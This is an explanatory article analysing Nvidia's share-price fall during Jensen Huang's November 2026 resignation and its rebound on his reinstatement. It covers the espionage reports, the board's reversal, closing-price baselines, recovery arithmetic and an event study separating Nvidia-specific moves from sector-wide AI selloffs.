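# Nvidia's share price during Jensen Huang's exit and return in November 2026, and fears of an AI bubble

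## Nvidia, Jensen Huang's exit and his return

Nvidia, an American company and the main supplier of AI chips, lost its chief executive for less than two weeks in November 2026. Jensen Huang, who co-founded the company and had run it for 33 years, resigned after press reports of extramarital affairs, one of them allegedly with a woman whom US officials suspected of spying for China. Nvidia's shares fell by roughly a quarter while he was out, then rose 31% on November 23, the day the board reinstated him. On the day of the resignation, Franzen (2026) asked in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigns* whether it would pop an AI bubble, meaning prices or investment well above what plausible future earnings can justify. Jared Bernstein, the economist who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, also linked the episode to fears of a bubble, and to Nvidia's practice of financing its own customers.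 After Huang's return, Jacobides (2026) argued in *Jensen Huang is back, but his departure exposed something* that the AI boom depends on who keeps the gains, regardless of who runs Nvidia.

### Supplier, investor and promoter

Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at the same time. GPUs originally drew the images in video games. Training AI models and running them for users takes mostly the same kind of arithmetic, so AI companies buy enormous numbers of GPUs and install them in data centers. Data centers now supply nearly all of Nvidia's revenue, $107.6 billion of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 25 (Dina, 2026, *‘We’ve got this’*).

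AMD also sells GPUs, Google designs its own AI processors, and Broadcom helps large customers develop theirs. But switching away from Nvidia is slow, partly because engineers have written so much software for its chips and partly because buyers commit well ahead. Ryuta Makino, an analyst at Gabelli Funds, expected no early damage from Huang's exit because many of the deals, and much of the supply chain, were "already locked up" (Almazora, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns as shares tumble on succession fears*).

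Nvidia also puts money and credit behind its customers. It owns stakes in the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI: Nvidia’s $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* (Parekh, 2026) cites a tally from the news site The Information showing that Nvidia had disclosed up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments for new data centers. Much of this support goes to neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out AI chips. Their landlords and lenders therefore had a direct interest in who was running Nvidia. On the day Huang left, *'That Nvidia guarantee is not worth what it was'* (Gioino, 2026) judged that the neoclouds had the most to lose.

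Huang did most of the promoting himself. In late October Elon Musk warned that more than 200 neoclouds could face large-scale failures or consolidation. In an interview at Nvidia's conference in Berlin, Huang replied that demand for their services had exceeded expectations and that their shortage of funding would pass, according to Liang (2026), in *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang clash over neocloud survival*. These companies buy Nvidia's chips, some of them with Nvidia's backing. Three days after the resignation, Parekh (2026), in *AI: The World Without the Kingmaker*, wrote that Huang had acted as investor and banker to the rest of the industry, secured memory and chip supplies in talks with other chief executives, and spoken for AI in Washington. This is one newsletter writer's generous assessment, but it gives a reason why investors in quite different companies might worry about a personnel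 matter at Nvidia, which Kahn (2026), in *The downfall of Jensen Huang, AI's $5.7 trillion man*, called the "linchpin of the AI boom".

Nvidia is so large that a fall in its share price alone is enough to pull down the S&P 500, a stock index that combines the share prices of about 500 large US companies into a single number. Companies count for more in the index if they have a larger market capitalization, which is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. Nvidia has about 24.1 billion shares, so each $1 change in its share price changes its market capitalization by about $24 billion. A fall of more than 10% in an index from a recent high is called a correction.

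### From the first report to the resignation

The New York Times reported on October 29 that a Chinese espionage operation had targeted Jensen Huang. Deutscher's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by a Chinese spy* (2026) summarizes the story, which concerned Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that bought Nvidia's chips. She is not related to Jensen Huang. The newspaper's sources said that she had developed a close relationship with him and that US authorities believed she was a Chinese asset. Intelligence officials also believed that he did not know she was trying to gather information for China. Beijing has denied that she was a spy, according to The Business Times' *Alleged Chinese spy at centre of Nvidia firestorm is in Beijing* (2026). Nvidia told The New York Times that meeting customers is part of a chief executive's job, and that it gives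 regional cloud customers nothing that bears on national security.

Shareholders risked more than losing Huang as chief executive over an affair. Nvidia could also lose revenue and face tighter export rules, whoever was in charge, if anyone proved that its chips had been illegally resold. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. About two years earlier, a Commerce Department official visiting a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia had found GPUs still in their boxes, which raised the suspicion that Megaspeed meant to ship them elsewhere. In 2025, by the same account, Alice Huang arranged for Megaspeed to buy about $2 billion worth of GPUs. Nvidia said an earlier investigation had "debunked" the claims of diversion, and Megaspeed has also denied wrongdoing. *Nvidia chair closes the door on Jensen Huang comeback* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the Commerce and Justice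 departments confirmed on November 16 that they were conducting a criminal investigation into Megaspeed.

On Sunday, November 8, Huang wrote in an email to Nvidia's employees, "I was unfaithful to my wife." Nvidia published the email as *A Message to Our Company*. He named no one, but the Financial Times reported that he had acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang. The board announced an independent investigation the same day, under a committee of independent directors. Nvidia said at the time that the board had confidence in Huang, and that it had no reason to think national security or company secrets had been harmed. According to Nvidia, the independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, two days later.

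On November 11 The New York Times reported a second relationship, with an Nvidia executive who reported to Huang. The board met, and the next morning Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive and kept her finance duties. Harvey C. Jones, a director since 1993 and a former head of the chip-design software company Synopsys, became Nvidia's first board chair. The directors began searching inside and outside the company for a permanent successor and gave no reason for Huang's departure. The shares opened more than 13% lower and then recovered part of the loss, according to ABC News' *Nvidia stock tumbles after CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026).

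Investors who spoke to Almazora that day disagreed about how far the damage would spread. Makino saw no immediate threat to Nvidia's results but worried about 2029 and 2030, after the company's planned Feynman generation of chips. He said that if Nvidia lost market share then, spending across the industry could suffer, because "a lot of this was propped up by Jensen himself". Bret Kenwell, an analyst at the broker eToro, thought the investment cycle was intact and warned against mistaking uncertainty about one company's leadership for the end of AI spending.

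### Eleven days or twelve

Accounts differ by a day on how long Huang was gone. Nvidia announced his resignation on November 12, "effective immediately", and Jones later gave the same date. But in its 8-K, the form on which US companies report major events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Nvidia reported that the board accepted the resignation on November 11. secwatch.observer's *Jensen Huang resigns as NVIDIA CEO* (2026), a machine-written summary of the filing, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026) also give November 11. The count to November 23 is therefore 12 days from the board's acceptance or 11 from the announcement.

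The difference matters little for the share price. Nvidia filed the form at 8:52 a.m. New York time on November 12, before the market opened, so on either count the last closing price before the announcement is that of November 11. The shares then traded for seven sessions without Huang in the job, from November 12 to November 20. Earlier reports that the board was considering removing him matter more, because investors had already read them and the price on November 11 reflected some of that fear.

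### The board refuses, then reverses

On November 17 Huang said publicly that he would be honored to return if the board approved. "I own my mistakes completely," he wrote on X. Hours later Jones ruled this out at the start of Nvidia's quarterly call with analysts. He said the board had accepted the resignation unanimously and "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". He now gave a reason for the resignation, saying it followed the disclosure of personal behavior that did not fit the company's code of conduct, standards and cultural norms. He did not say whether Huang or someone else had made the disclosure. The board had hired a search firm, and that same day it set up a committee on national security and export control.

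Jones said the board was unanimous in accepting Huang's resignation but did not say the same about keeping him out, and the directors may have been less united on that. The news site Semafor reported that three directors were pushing for his return, according to Dina.

Outside pressure grew over the following days. Almazora (2026) reported in *Back by popular demand* that an open letter called "Stand with Jensen" had more than 206,000 signatures by the morning of November 23, by its own website's count. Musk signed it, as did the heads of Shopify and Epic Games. More than 10,000 signers described themselves as Nvidia employees, but a petition attracts only people who agree with it, and Kress had told analysts that staff had "diverse opinions". Two investment firms that own Nvidia shares, Altimeter Capital and Atreides Management, asked the board to keep Huang's return possible. In a letter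 on November 20, Methuselah Advisors, an investment banking advisory firm, questioned whether the directors had met their legal duties to shareholders. Nvidia's shares fell 14% that day, after a report that the SEC was looking into possible accounting issues at the company.

Ben Preston, who manages a global share portfolio at Orbis, said that Huang's return would not necessarily solve Nvidia's problems, such as its use of its own balance sheet to fund sales.

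On Sunday, November 22, President Trump wrote that he hoped the board would rehire Huang, calling it "the best thing for the company" and good for the country. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier urged Nvidia to choose an outsider as chief executive. Asked about this on CBS, he replied that Huang was "on the outside now".

The next day, the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately. According to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026), Trump had let the news slip moments earlier in a phone call with a PBS reporter. Jones stayed on as chair. Nvidia thanked Kress for serving as interim chief and indicated that she would continue as chief financial officer.

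### What the board and the government said

Nvidia gave two reasons for the reversal. It said the directors were satisfied with Huang's candor and ability to lead after a series of discussions and meetings with him. It also said input from senior levels of the US government had left them confident that his return "poses no national security risk".

The directors did not disclose what they had asked Huang or what he had answered. They also did not mention the code of conduct, which Jones had given as the background to the resignation six days earlier. *Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO* (Dotson, 2026) noted that the board did not address the affairs at all. On national security, the directors relied on the government because their own committee had not finished its investigation. They promised that the investigation would "proceed to conclusion" with Huang's cooperation.

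The government's position reached the public mainly through Trump. In a post after the announcement, he wrote that the government had "no reason to believe" Huang's return posed any risk to national security. Global Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO with immediate effect* (2026) quotes him as adding that, according to the attorney general, federal officials had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. This is consistent with what intelligence officials reportedly believed in October, that Huang had been an unwitting target. But Trump did not clear Nvidia or Megaspeed, and in the same post he told Nvidia to continue its internal investigation into whether it had complied with export controls.

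*Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Trump also said he had "convinced" the board. Critics objected both to the political involvement and to reinstating Huang while investigations were still open. The board's account is compatible with Trump's claim, because the board mentioned government input without saying what it was. Dan Ives, an analyst who welcomed the decision, said more bluntly that the board "knew it had no choice".

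The inquiries continued after Huang's return. Besides the board's investigation and the criminal case concerning Megaspeed, the SEC had opened a civil probe into whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors, according to The Wall Street Journal. Nvidia began looking for a chief compliance officer, a new position. Three House committees scheduled a closed-door interview with Huang for December 1 about the possible diversion of advanced Nvidia chips to China. The Senate Banking Committee also wanted him to testify publicly but had not set a date by the time he returned to work.

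## How far the shares fell and how much they recovered

Nvidia's shares lost 28% in the seven trading sessions without Huang as chief executive. They rose 31% on the day he returned, which did not quite make up for the loss, and by December 4 about two-thirds of that rise had gone. Other figures for the fall, ranging from 14% to 47%, are also correct, but each is measured from a different closing price.

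### Closing prices from October 6 to December 4

The table lists Nvidia's closing price on selected days, which is the last price of the regular trading session ending at 4 p.m. in New York. Prices marked "about" are calculated from a reported percentage change. All market capitalizations are based on 24.1 billion shares.

| Date | Close | Below the October 6 record | Market capitalization |
|---|---|---|---|
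| October 6 | $239.24 | – | $5.77 trillion |
| October 30 | about $204.63 | 14.5% | $4.93 trillion |
| November 3 | $206.69 | 13.6% | $4.98 trillion |
| November 5 | $181.60 | 24.1% | $4.38 trillion |
| November 6 | $186.64 | 22.0% | $4.50 trillion |
| November 11 | about $173.73 | 27.4% | $4.19 trillion |
| November 12 | about $166.19 | 30.5% | $4.01 trillion |
| November 13 | $162.85 | 31.9% | $3.92 trillion |
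| November 19 | about $146 | 39% | $3.5 trillion |
| November 20 | $125.53 | 47.5% | $3.03 trillion |
| November 23 | $165.05 | 31.0% | $3.98 trillion |
| November 24 | about $155 | 35% | $3.7 trillion |
| November 25 | about $149 | 38% | $3.6 trillion |
| December 3 | about $150.57 | 37.1% | $3.63 trillion |
| December 4 | about $138.81 | 42.0% | $3.35 trillion |

The record close comes from Dow Jones' *Nvidia on Track for Lowest Close Since July 2025* (2026), a list of statistics from the morning of November 16, when the shares stood at $160.86, down 7.41% over three sessions. Dividing $160.86 by 0.9259 gives $173.73 for November 11, the last close before Nvidia announced the resignation. The list also includes a 2.01% fall on November 13, which puts the November 12 close at $166.19, and a 21.39% fall since the end of October, which gives the October 30 figure. The prices for the first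 week of November come from two routine stock notes, Lincoln's *NVIDIA (NASDAQ:NVDA) Shares Climb 2.3%* (2026) and Rich's *NVIDIA (NASDAQ:NVDA) Shares Up 2.8%* (2026).

The two most important closing prices, $125.53 on Friday, November 20, and $165.05 on Monday, November 23, are calculated from an example in *Jensen Huang Is Back and Nvidia Just Soared 31%* (Phillips, 2026). In it, an imaginary retiree's 2,000 shares were worth $251,060 on the Friday and $330,100 on the Monday.

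MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock clinches a stretch of weekly losses not seen since 2008* (2026) reports that Nvidia lost roughly $1.16 trillion of market capitalization over the seven sessions to November 20. This supports the calculated price of $173.73 for November 11, because a drop from that price to $125.53, multiplied by 24.1 billion shares, comes to the same amount.

The closing prices for November 24 and 25 are the least certain and could be off by a dollar or two. *Nvidia Stock Has Now Fallen* (Tangermann, 2026) put the price at around $142 during trading on November 25, down a little over 8% on the day, so the November 24 close must have been near $155. The shares closed 3.9% lower on November 25, at about $149 (Bomey, 2026, *Stocks sink as Jensen Huang sugar high fades*).

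### Falls during the day and falls at the close

Nvidia's price moved so much within a day that reports written a few hours apart give different figures. On November 12, the shares opened down more than 13%, at around $151, but closed down 4.3%.

Nvidia's shares closed down 7.81% on December 4, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). They had fallen further earlier in the day. About an hour into trading they were at $136.81, down 9.14%, according to *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026), a news flash from the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻. An hour before the close they were down 8.1%, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). The news flash's figures imply that the shares closed at $150.57 the day before, and a 7.81% fall from that price implies a close of $138.81 on December 4.

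*Nvidia stock soars after Jensen Huang reinstated* (Bomey, 2026) put the share price at just over $158 five minutes after the market opened on the day of Huang's return. That was about 26% above Friday's close, and the price rose about another $7 by the end of the session.

Closing prices are the better measure because there is one per day and everyone uses the same one, but they miss after-hours trading, which matters for November 11. Two headlines from 每日经济新闻 put the shares down 4% and then 9% after hours. Both are dated November 12 Beijing time, when it was still the evening of November 11 in New York. Investors were therefore already selling heavily the night before Nvidia's announcement. Because the November 11 close came before most of this reaction to the resignation, it is a cleaner starting point than the timing of the announcement alone would suggest.

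Dow Jones's counts of rising and falling days imply that the shares fell on both November 9 and November 10, the first two sessions after Huang's email.

### Which baseline to use

MarketWatch reported that Nvidia's shares closed on November 20 down 14% on the day, nearly 23% on the week and more than 47% from their October record. Measuring how the shares moved during Huang's absence requires a different baseline from these three. The next table lists the main candidates and the rise that would have been needed to return to each.

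| Baseline | Fall to November 20 | Rise needed to undo it | November 23 close against baseline | December 4 close against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 6, the record | 47.5% | 90.6% | 31.0% lower | 42.0% lower |
| November 6, before Huang's email | 32.7% | 48.7% | 11.6% lower | 25.6% lower |
| November 11, before the announcement | 27.7% | 38.4% | 5.0% lower | 20.1% lower |
| November 12, after the first session | 24.5% | 32.4% | 0.7% lower | 16.5% lower |

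Counting from November 11, Nvidia's shares fell 28% over the seven trading sessions that Huang was out. This figure does not isolate the effect of his absence, because the rest of the market was also moving and other bad news about Nvidia arrived in the same days.

The figure of 24%, or "roughly a quarter", uses a baseline one day later. It compares $125.53 with the November 12 close of $166.19, the first close after a full session in which Huang's exit was public. This baseline is suitable for measuring the fall after the initial shock, but it understates the fall over his whole absence because it leaves out the 4.3% that the shares lost on the first day.

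Nvidia's shares lost $48.20 each between November 11 and November 20. About $7.50 of that, less than a sixth, came on November 12, the day of Huang's resignation. Roughly $20, more than two-fifths, came on November 20, the day of the news about the SEC's inquiry and the last day before his return.

Measured from the November 6 close of $186.64, the fall was 33%, which includes the effect of Huang's admission that weekend. The shares had begun the year at about $186.50, so Nvidia had already lost almost all of its gain for 2026 before he wrote the email.

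The 47% fall from the October record is what an investor lost by buying at the worst moment. It is the largest of the figures because people choose a peak as the baseline only after they know the price fell from there. It also has the least to do with Huang's exit. The shares fell 27.4% from October 6 to November 11 and another 27.7% from November 11 to November 20, so about half the decline in proportional terms, and more than half in dollars ($65.51 of $113.71), came before Nvidia announced that he was leaving. The price fell 12% over November 4 and 5 alone, which left it 24% below the record a week before the resignation. This 24% is unrelated to the 24% given above.

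### What a 31% rise undid

Reversing a percentage fall takes a larger percentage rise, because the rise starts from a lower price. If a $100 share falls 24% to $76, it must rise by 24/76, or about 32%, to return to $100. In general, a fall of *f* (written as a fraction) takes a rise of *f*/(1 − *f*) to reverse. The difference is small for falls of a few percent, but a share that loses nearly half its value must nearly double to recover.

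Nvidia's shares fell 24.5% from their November 12 close, so a full recovery required a 32.4% rise. They rose 31.48% on November 23, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). They finished $1.14 below the November 12 close.

The shares fell 24.5% and then rose 31.5%, which left them 0.7% below their starting price (0.755 × 1.315 = 0.993). Adding the two percentages would wrongly give a gain of about 7%, because the rebound is measured from the lower price.

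The shares would have had to rise 38.4% to return to their November 11 close. The rally recovered $39.52 of the $48.20 lost since then, or 82%, leaving the shares $8.68 below their price before the announcement. They ended the day above the November 13 close of $162.85, so a single session reversed all of the previous week's 23% loss. The rally recovered about a third of the fall from the October record.

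### The records

On November 20, Nvidia's shares finished their seventh losing week in a row, the longest such run since July 2008, when the company had issued a profit warning and was dealing with defects in some of its chips. A losing week is one in which the shares close lower on Friday than they did the Friday before. The run began in the week of October 5 to 9, even though the shares set their record that Tuesday. Three of the seven weeks had ended before the espionage report of October 29, and five before Huang resigned.

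That Friday, Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told MarketWatch he expected the price to settle the following week, but thought nobody would hurry to buy until Nvidia had a new chief executive. David Miller, the chief investment officer of Catalyst Funds, also told MarketWatch that the length of the losing run "tells us very little about where the bottom is". He thought a sharp rebound was possible, but wanted more clarity about the leadership and the investigations before trusting it to last. The shares rebounded on the next trading day.

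Nvidia's one-day gain in market capitalization was the largest any company has recorded, according to Xinhua, which put it at nearly $1 trillion. The closing prices imply about $952 billion. Only a company that was already enormous could have set this dollar record. Oracle's shares rose by a larger percentage, 36%, on September 10, 2025.

Phillips went through the daily prices of 35 of the largest US stocks since 2007, looking for companies worth at least $500 billion that had gained 20% or more in a day. There were six cases before Nvidia's. A week later, five of the six shares were below their close on the day of the jump, with a median loss of 3%. After a year, five were above it, with a median gain of 47%, while Oracle was down 54%.

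Phillips concluded that the days after such a jump have been a poor time to buy, but that the jump alone has not been a good reason to sell. Phillips acknowledges that six cases are very few. All six also occurred between May 2023 and September 2025, and two involved Tesla, so the one-year gains may reflect a good period for large technology companies more than what usually follows a jump.

### How much of the rally was left

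The shares fell again the next day, November 24, losing about 6%. Choe (2026) reported in *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* that the surge in AI stocks "quickly fizzled". During trading on November 25, the shares fell to around $142 before recovering to about $149. Over the two sessions, they lost roughly two-fifths of what they had gained in the rally. David Morrison, an analyst at the broker Trade Nation quoted by Tangermann, said that some investors had used Monday's jump to reduce their holdings in AI companies.

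That day Bomey reported that Nvidia had lost nearly $1 trillion of market capitalization "since the Huang scandal broke". Bomey gave no starting date, but the figure best fits the loss since the November 6 close, which was about $0.9 trillion. The loss since November 11 was only about $0.6 trillion.

The price then steadied. It rose 2.8% on December 1, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Gains 2.8% as U.S. Stocks Extend Rally* (2026), and was about $150.57 on December 3. On December 4 it fell 7.81%, after a report that Nvidia would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts and amid new doubts about OpenAI's revenue.

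The rally added $39.52 to Nvidia's share price, taking it from $125.53 to $165.05. By the close on December 4, the shares had lost $26.24, or 66% of that gain. They fell $11.76 on December 4 alone, almost as much as the $14.48 they lost over the previous seven sessions. Comparing the 16% fall with the 31% rise understates the loss, at about half the rally, because the fall is measured from a higher starting price.

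Nvidia's shares fell 16% in eight sessions, more than in any of the six earlier cases after five sessions. The largest of those earlier falls was Tesla's 11% in April 2025. Nvidia's shares were still 10.6% above their November 20 low, but they would have had to rise another 25% to return to their November 11 close.

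## How much of the movement came from Nvidia and how much from the AI sector

Nvidia fell largely on its own until November 13, and the rest of the AI sector fell with it the following week. Nvidia and the S&P 500 both set records on October 6. By November 13, Nvidia's shares were down 31.9% from their record and the index only 3.3% (Ro, 2026, *Glad I’ve been diversified*). A week later, Nvidia was down 47.5% and the index 11.6% (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). Most of the index's loss therefore came between November 16 and 20, the second week of Huang's absence.

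Over the seven trading sessions without Huang, the S&P 500 fell 9.3% and Nvidia fell 28%. Judging how much of the 28% was specific to Nvidia requires an estimate of how far its shares would have fallen anyway in such a market.

### Abnormal returns

Economists do this with an event study, which compares a share's movement on the day of some news with the movement they would have expected without it. The difference is the abnormal return:

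*AR* = *R* − (*α* + *β* × *R*ₘ)

Here *R* is the share's return (the percentage change in its price) on the day, and *R*ₘ is the return of the market, usually a broad index. *β* (beta) is the share's usual sensitivity to the market. A share with a *β* of 2 tends to rise or fall 2% when the index rises or falls 1%. *α* (alpha) is the share's average return on days when the market does not move. Researchers usually estimate *α* and *β* from several months of daily returns before the event, so that the event cannot distort them.

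The calculations set *α* to zero, because it is tiny over one day, and assume a *β* of 2, which is a round number rather than an estimate from Nvidia's past returns. This *β* is high compared with the market average of 1, so it attributes a large part of each movement to the market and leaves less for Nvidia. The returns come from three daily market reports by Xinhua: *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026) for November 12, *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) for November 20, and the report on the day of Huang's return.

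| Day | Nvidia | S&P 500 | Predicted for Nvidia | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 12 | −4.34% | −0.35% | −0.70% | −3.6% |
| November 20 | −14.01% | −3.70% | −7.40% | −6.6% |
| November 23 | +31.48% | +4.73% | +9.46% | +22.0% |

The market barely moved on November 12, so nearly all of Nvidia's 4.3% fall was abnormal whatever *β* one assumes. But Kiplinger's *Stocks Slip as Wall Street Weighs Nvidia's CEO Crisis* noted that the fall was not among Nvidia's ten largest one-day losses of the previous two years.

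The result for November 20 depends much more on the assumed *β*. The abnormal return would be −10.3% with a *β* of 1 and −2.9% with a *β* of 3. *β* would have to be 3.8 for the market to account for all of Nvidia's fall that day. It would have to be 6.7 to account for all of the rise on November 23, which is implausibly high, so most of that rise was specific to Nvidia for any reasonable *β*.

Similar raw returns can hide very different abnormal returns, as they did for Nvidia on two Mondays in November. On November 9, the first trading day after Huang's email to employees, Nvidia fell 4.3% while the S&P 500 rose 2.4%, according to Kiplinger's *Dow Adds 1,104 Points Even as Nvidia Sinks*. On November 16, it fell 4.1% while the index fell 1.9%, a figure that EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang’s Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO* (2026) took from the Associated Press. The abnormal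 return was about −9% on the first Monday but only −0.3% on the second, when Nvidia fell about as much as a share with a *β* of 2 would be expected to.

The same arithmetic gives a rough split for Huang's whole absence, when Nvidia's shares fell 28% and the index fell 9.3%. With a *β* of 2, the index's loss accounts for 18.6 percentage points of Nvidia's fall, and the remaining 9 or so, about a third, are specific to Nvidia. With a *β* of 1, the part specific to Nvidia rises to about two-thirds.

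### The S&P 500 without Nvidia

Nvidia is a large part of the S&P 500, so these calculations compare it partly with itself. When its shares jump 31%, they lift the index. The formula then treats the higher index as a stronger market, predicts a larger rise for Nvidia and gives too small an abnormal return. To correct this, one can work out the return of the other companies in the index:

*R*ᵣ = (*R*ₘ − *w* × *R*) / (1 − *w*)

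*R*ᵣ is the return of the rest of the index, *R* is again Nvidia's return, and *w* is Nvidia's weight, its share of the index's total value at the previous close. The weight had shrunk as the share price fell. CFi.CN's *英伟达重挫25%仍绑指数基金 每千元含57元风险几何* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, gives the weight as 8.6% in early October and 5.7% in early December. On November 20 Nvidia's shares were at 52.5% of their October 6 value and the index was at 88.4%, so the weight was about 8.6% × 0.525 / 0.884, or 5.1%.

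On November 23, Nvidia contributed 1.6 percentage points of the index's 4.73% rise, about a third. By the formula, the other companies together rose (4.73 − 0.051 × 31.48) / (1 − 0.051) = 3.3%.

Nvidia's weight in the index is approximate. In the week of Huang's return, Nvidia gained 19.88% and added 83.13 points to an index that had started at 6,910.39, according to the November 28 issue of Der Stieg's newsletter *Beneath the Index* (2026). Those figures imply a weight of about 6%, which would mean the rest of the index rose 3.0%. The difference is too small to matter much here.

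The next table repeats the event study with the rest of the index as the market, again with a *β* of 2.

| Day | Nvidia's weight at the previous close | Rest of the S&P 500 | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 12 | 6.4% | −0.1% | −4.2% |
| November 20 | 5.7% | −3.1% | −7.9% |
| November 23 | 5.1% | +3.3% | +24.9% |

The correction makes every abnormal return larger. The rest of the index fell about 8.0% over the seven sessions without Huang, so the part of the 28% fall specific to Nvidia rises from a third to about two-fifths.

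The technology sector of the S&P 500 rose 9.03% on November 23. Without Nvidia, which makes up about a seventh of the sector, it rose roughly 5%. Nvidia's own share price has more effect on a narrower index like this one, though such an index seems a fairer comparison for a chip company.

### What else was pushing AI shares down

AI shares were already falling a week before the first report about Huang. On October 22 the S&P 500 lost 1.2%, its worst day since July, and the Nasdaq composite, which has more technology companies, lost 2.6%. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026) called the drop the latest "shudder" for AI stocks. Weak forecasts from the chipmaker Intel were another early disappointment.

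The midterm elections on November 3 did more damage. Democrats won widely, and *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns* (Compton, 2026) reported that investors were reconsidering the AI boom and the future of data center building. Bomey wrote that voters also "overwhelmingly backed data center moratoriums". Candidates who wanted to slow construction won at both the federal and state level, according to *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026). If states restrict new data centers, every supplier has fewer places to sell to, even the one with the best chip.

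On November 5 the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies, fell 12.25%. AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) described a "wipeout" for companies involved in building AI data centers. Nvidia fell 9.26%, less than the chip index, and *Nvidia Is the Biggest Bet in Your Index Fund* (Mauck, 2026) noted that it did so "on a morning with no company news". Of Nvidia's large falls that month, this one is the easiest to attribute to the sector.

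Investors also grew more worried about higher interest rates over the same weeks. Higher rates make it more expensive to borrow for new data centers. They also reduce what investors will pay today for profits that are years away, which hurts the shares of fast-growing companies most. On November 10 the government reported that consumer prices had risen 0.4% in October, more than forecasters expected. Traders raised their estimate of the chance of a December rate rise from 84% on November 9 to 91% by November 12, when the yield on 10-year US government bonds had reached 5.1%. By November 20 they considered a rise nearly certain.

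But interest rates are a poor explanation for the worst day, November 20. The 10-year yield fell as low as 4.91% that day, from 5.05% the day before, because investors were selling shares and buying government bonds. Lower yields should have supported AI shares a little.

The AI developer Anthropic began trading on November 19, after selling shares to the public at $83 each in the largest stock market debut ever. The price reached $115.10 soon after trading opened, but closed the next day at $88.91, down 8.5% on the day and 23% from that high. Mark Hackett, chief market strategist at Nationwide, told Bomey that the debut had become a "sentiment inflection point" and that the slide had pulled down the shares of other AI companies. It could plausibly have affected Nvidia too, because AI developers pay for much of the computing that Nvidia's chips perform and can spend more if investors value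 them highly.

But Anthropic's slide came too late to explain most of Nvidia's fall. AI shares were already dropping on the day of Anthropic's debut, even though its own stock got a strong welcome, according to AP's *Wall Street continues on losing streak as Dow drops 1,100 points* (2026). By then, Nvidia's shares had lost about $28 of the $48 they fell while Huang was out. The wider sell-off may also have partly caused Anthropic's slide, since anyone who wanted to own less AI stock on November 20 could sell Anthropic as easily as Nvidia.

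### Rivals, suppliers and customers

Other companies' shares offer a different check, because a cause that affects the whole sector should move them too.

| Company | Week to November 13 | November 12 | November 20 | November 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −12.75% | −4.34% | −14.01% | +31.48% |
| AMD | +18.93% | +5.86% | down more than 10% | +6.85% |
| Micron | +12.80% | −1.6% | down more than 10% | up about 19% |
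| CoreWeave | +14.50% | −6.9% | −12.02% | +22.32% |
| S&P 500 | +2.51% | −0.35% | −3.70% | +4.73% |

In the week that began with Huang's admission and included his resignation, Nvidia alone took 71 points off the S&P 500, but the index still gained 185 and all 11 of its sectors rose, according to the November 14 issue of Der Stieg's *Beneath the Index* (2026). By November 12, AMD had regained its October 29 level, while Nvidia's shares were about 19% below their October 30 close. A general loss of faith in AI would very likely have hurt AMD, Nvidia's closest rival, as well.

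*Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022* (Ehsan, 2026) had already concluded on November 11 that the damage was specific to Nvidia, because Nvidia lost 18.29% over the five sessions to November 10 while AMD gained and Broadcom was flat. That is too simple for the whole period, which contains two different episodes. Nvidia fell 12% on November 4 and 5, in the sell-off after the elections. It fell another 9.5% on November 9 and 10, although the market rose strongly on November 9. AMD also fell in the first episode but then recovered, while Nvidia did not.

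AMD is also an imperfect comparison. It rose 13.3% on November 9 after an Oppenheimer analyst upgraded it, citing management's expectation that revenue would grow more than 80% the following year. That news would have lifted AMD whether or not Huang was in trouble.

AMD and Broadcom both rose more than 5% on November 12 because investors thought they would win business from a weakened Nvidia. Sebastien Naji, an analyst at William Blair, upgraded AMD that morning, partly because of Nvidia's "growing leadership and regulatory imbroglio". Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital Management, told Xinhua that customers would switch if other companies' chips became better than Nvidia's, and that demand for chips was "not going down".

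Shares in companies that do business with Nvidia fell instead. *Nvidia Fell 14% After Jensen Huang Quit. Why Did AMD Rise?* (Ruchica S, 2026) described the same split between competitors and businesses that depend on Nvidia's chips. Micron, which sells memory to Nvidia, fell 1.6%, and CoreWeave, in which Nvidia holds a large stake, fell 6.9%. Nebius, another AI cloud company, fell 16.84%, but it had just published its quarterly results, so its fall is weak evidence of how investors reacted to Huang's exit.

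Ro compared the week to one in February 2022, when Meta's shares fell 21% after disappointing results and the S&P 500 gained 1.5%. Ro wrote on November 15 that investors seemed to think the effects of Nvidia's trouble would stay mostly within the company, but that the fallout could still prove more severe. Over the next five sessions, the S&P 500 lost 8.6%.

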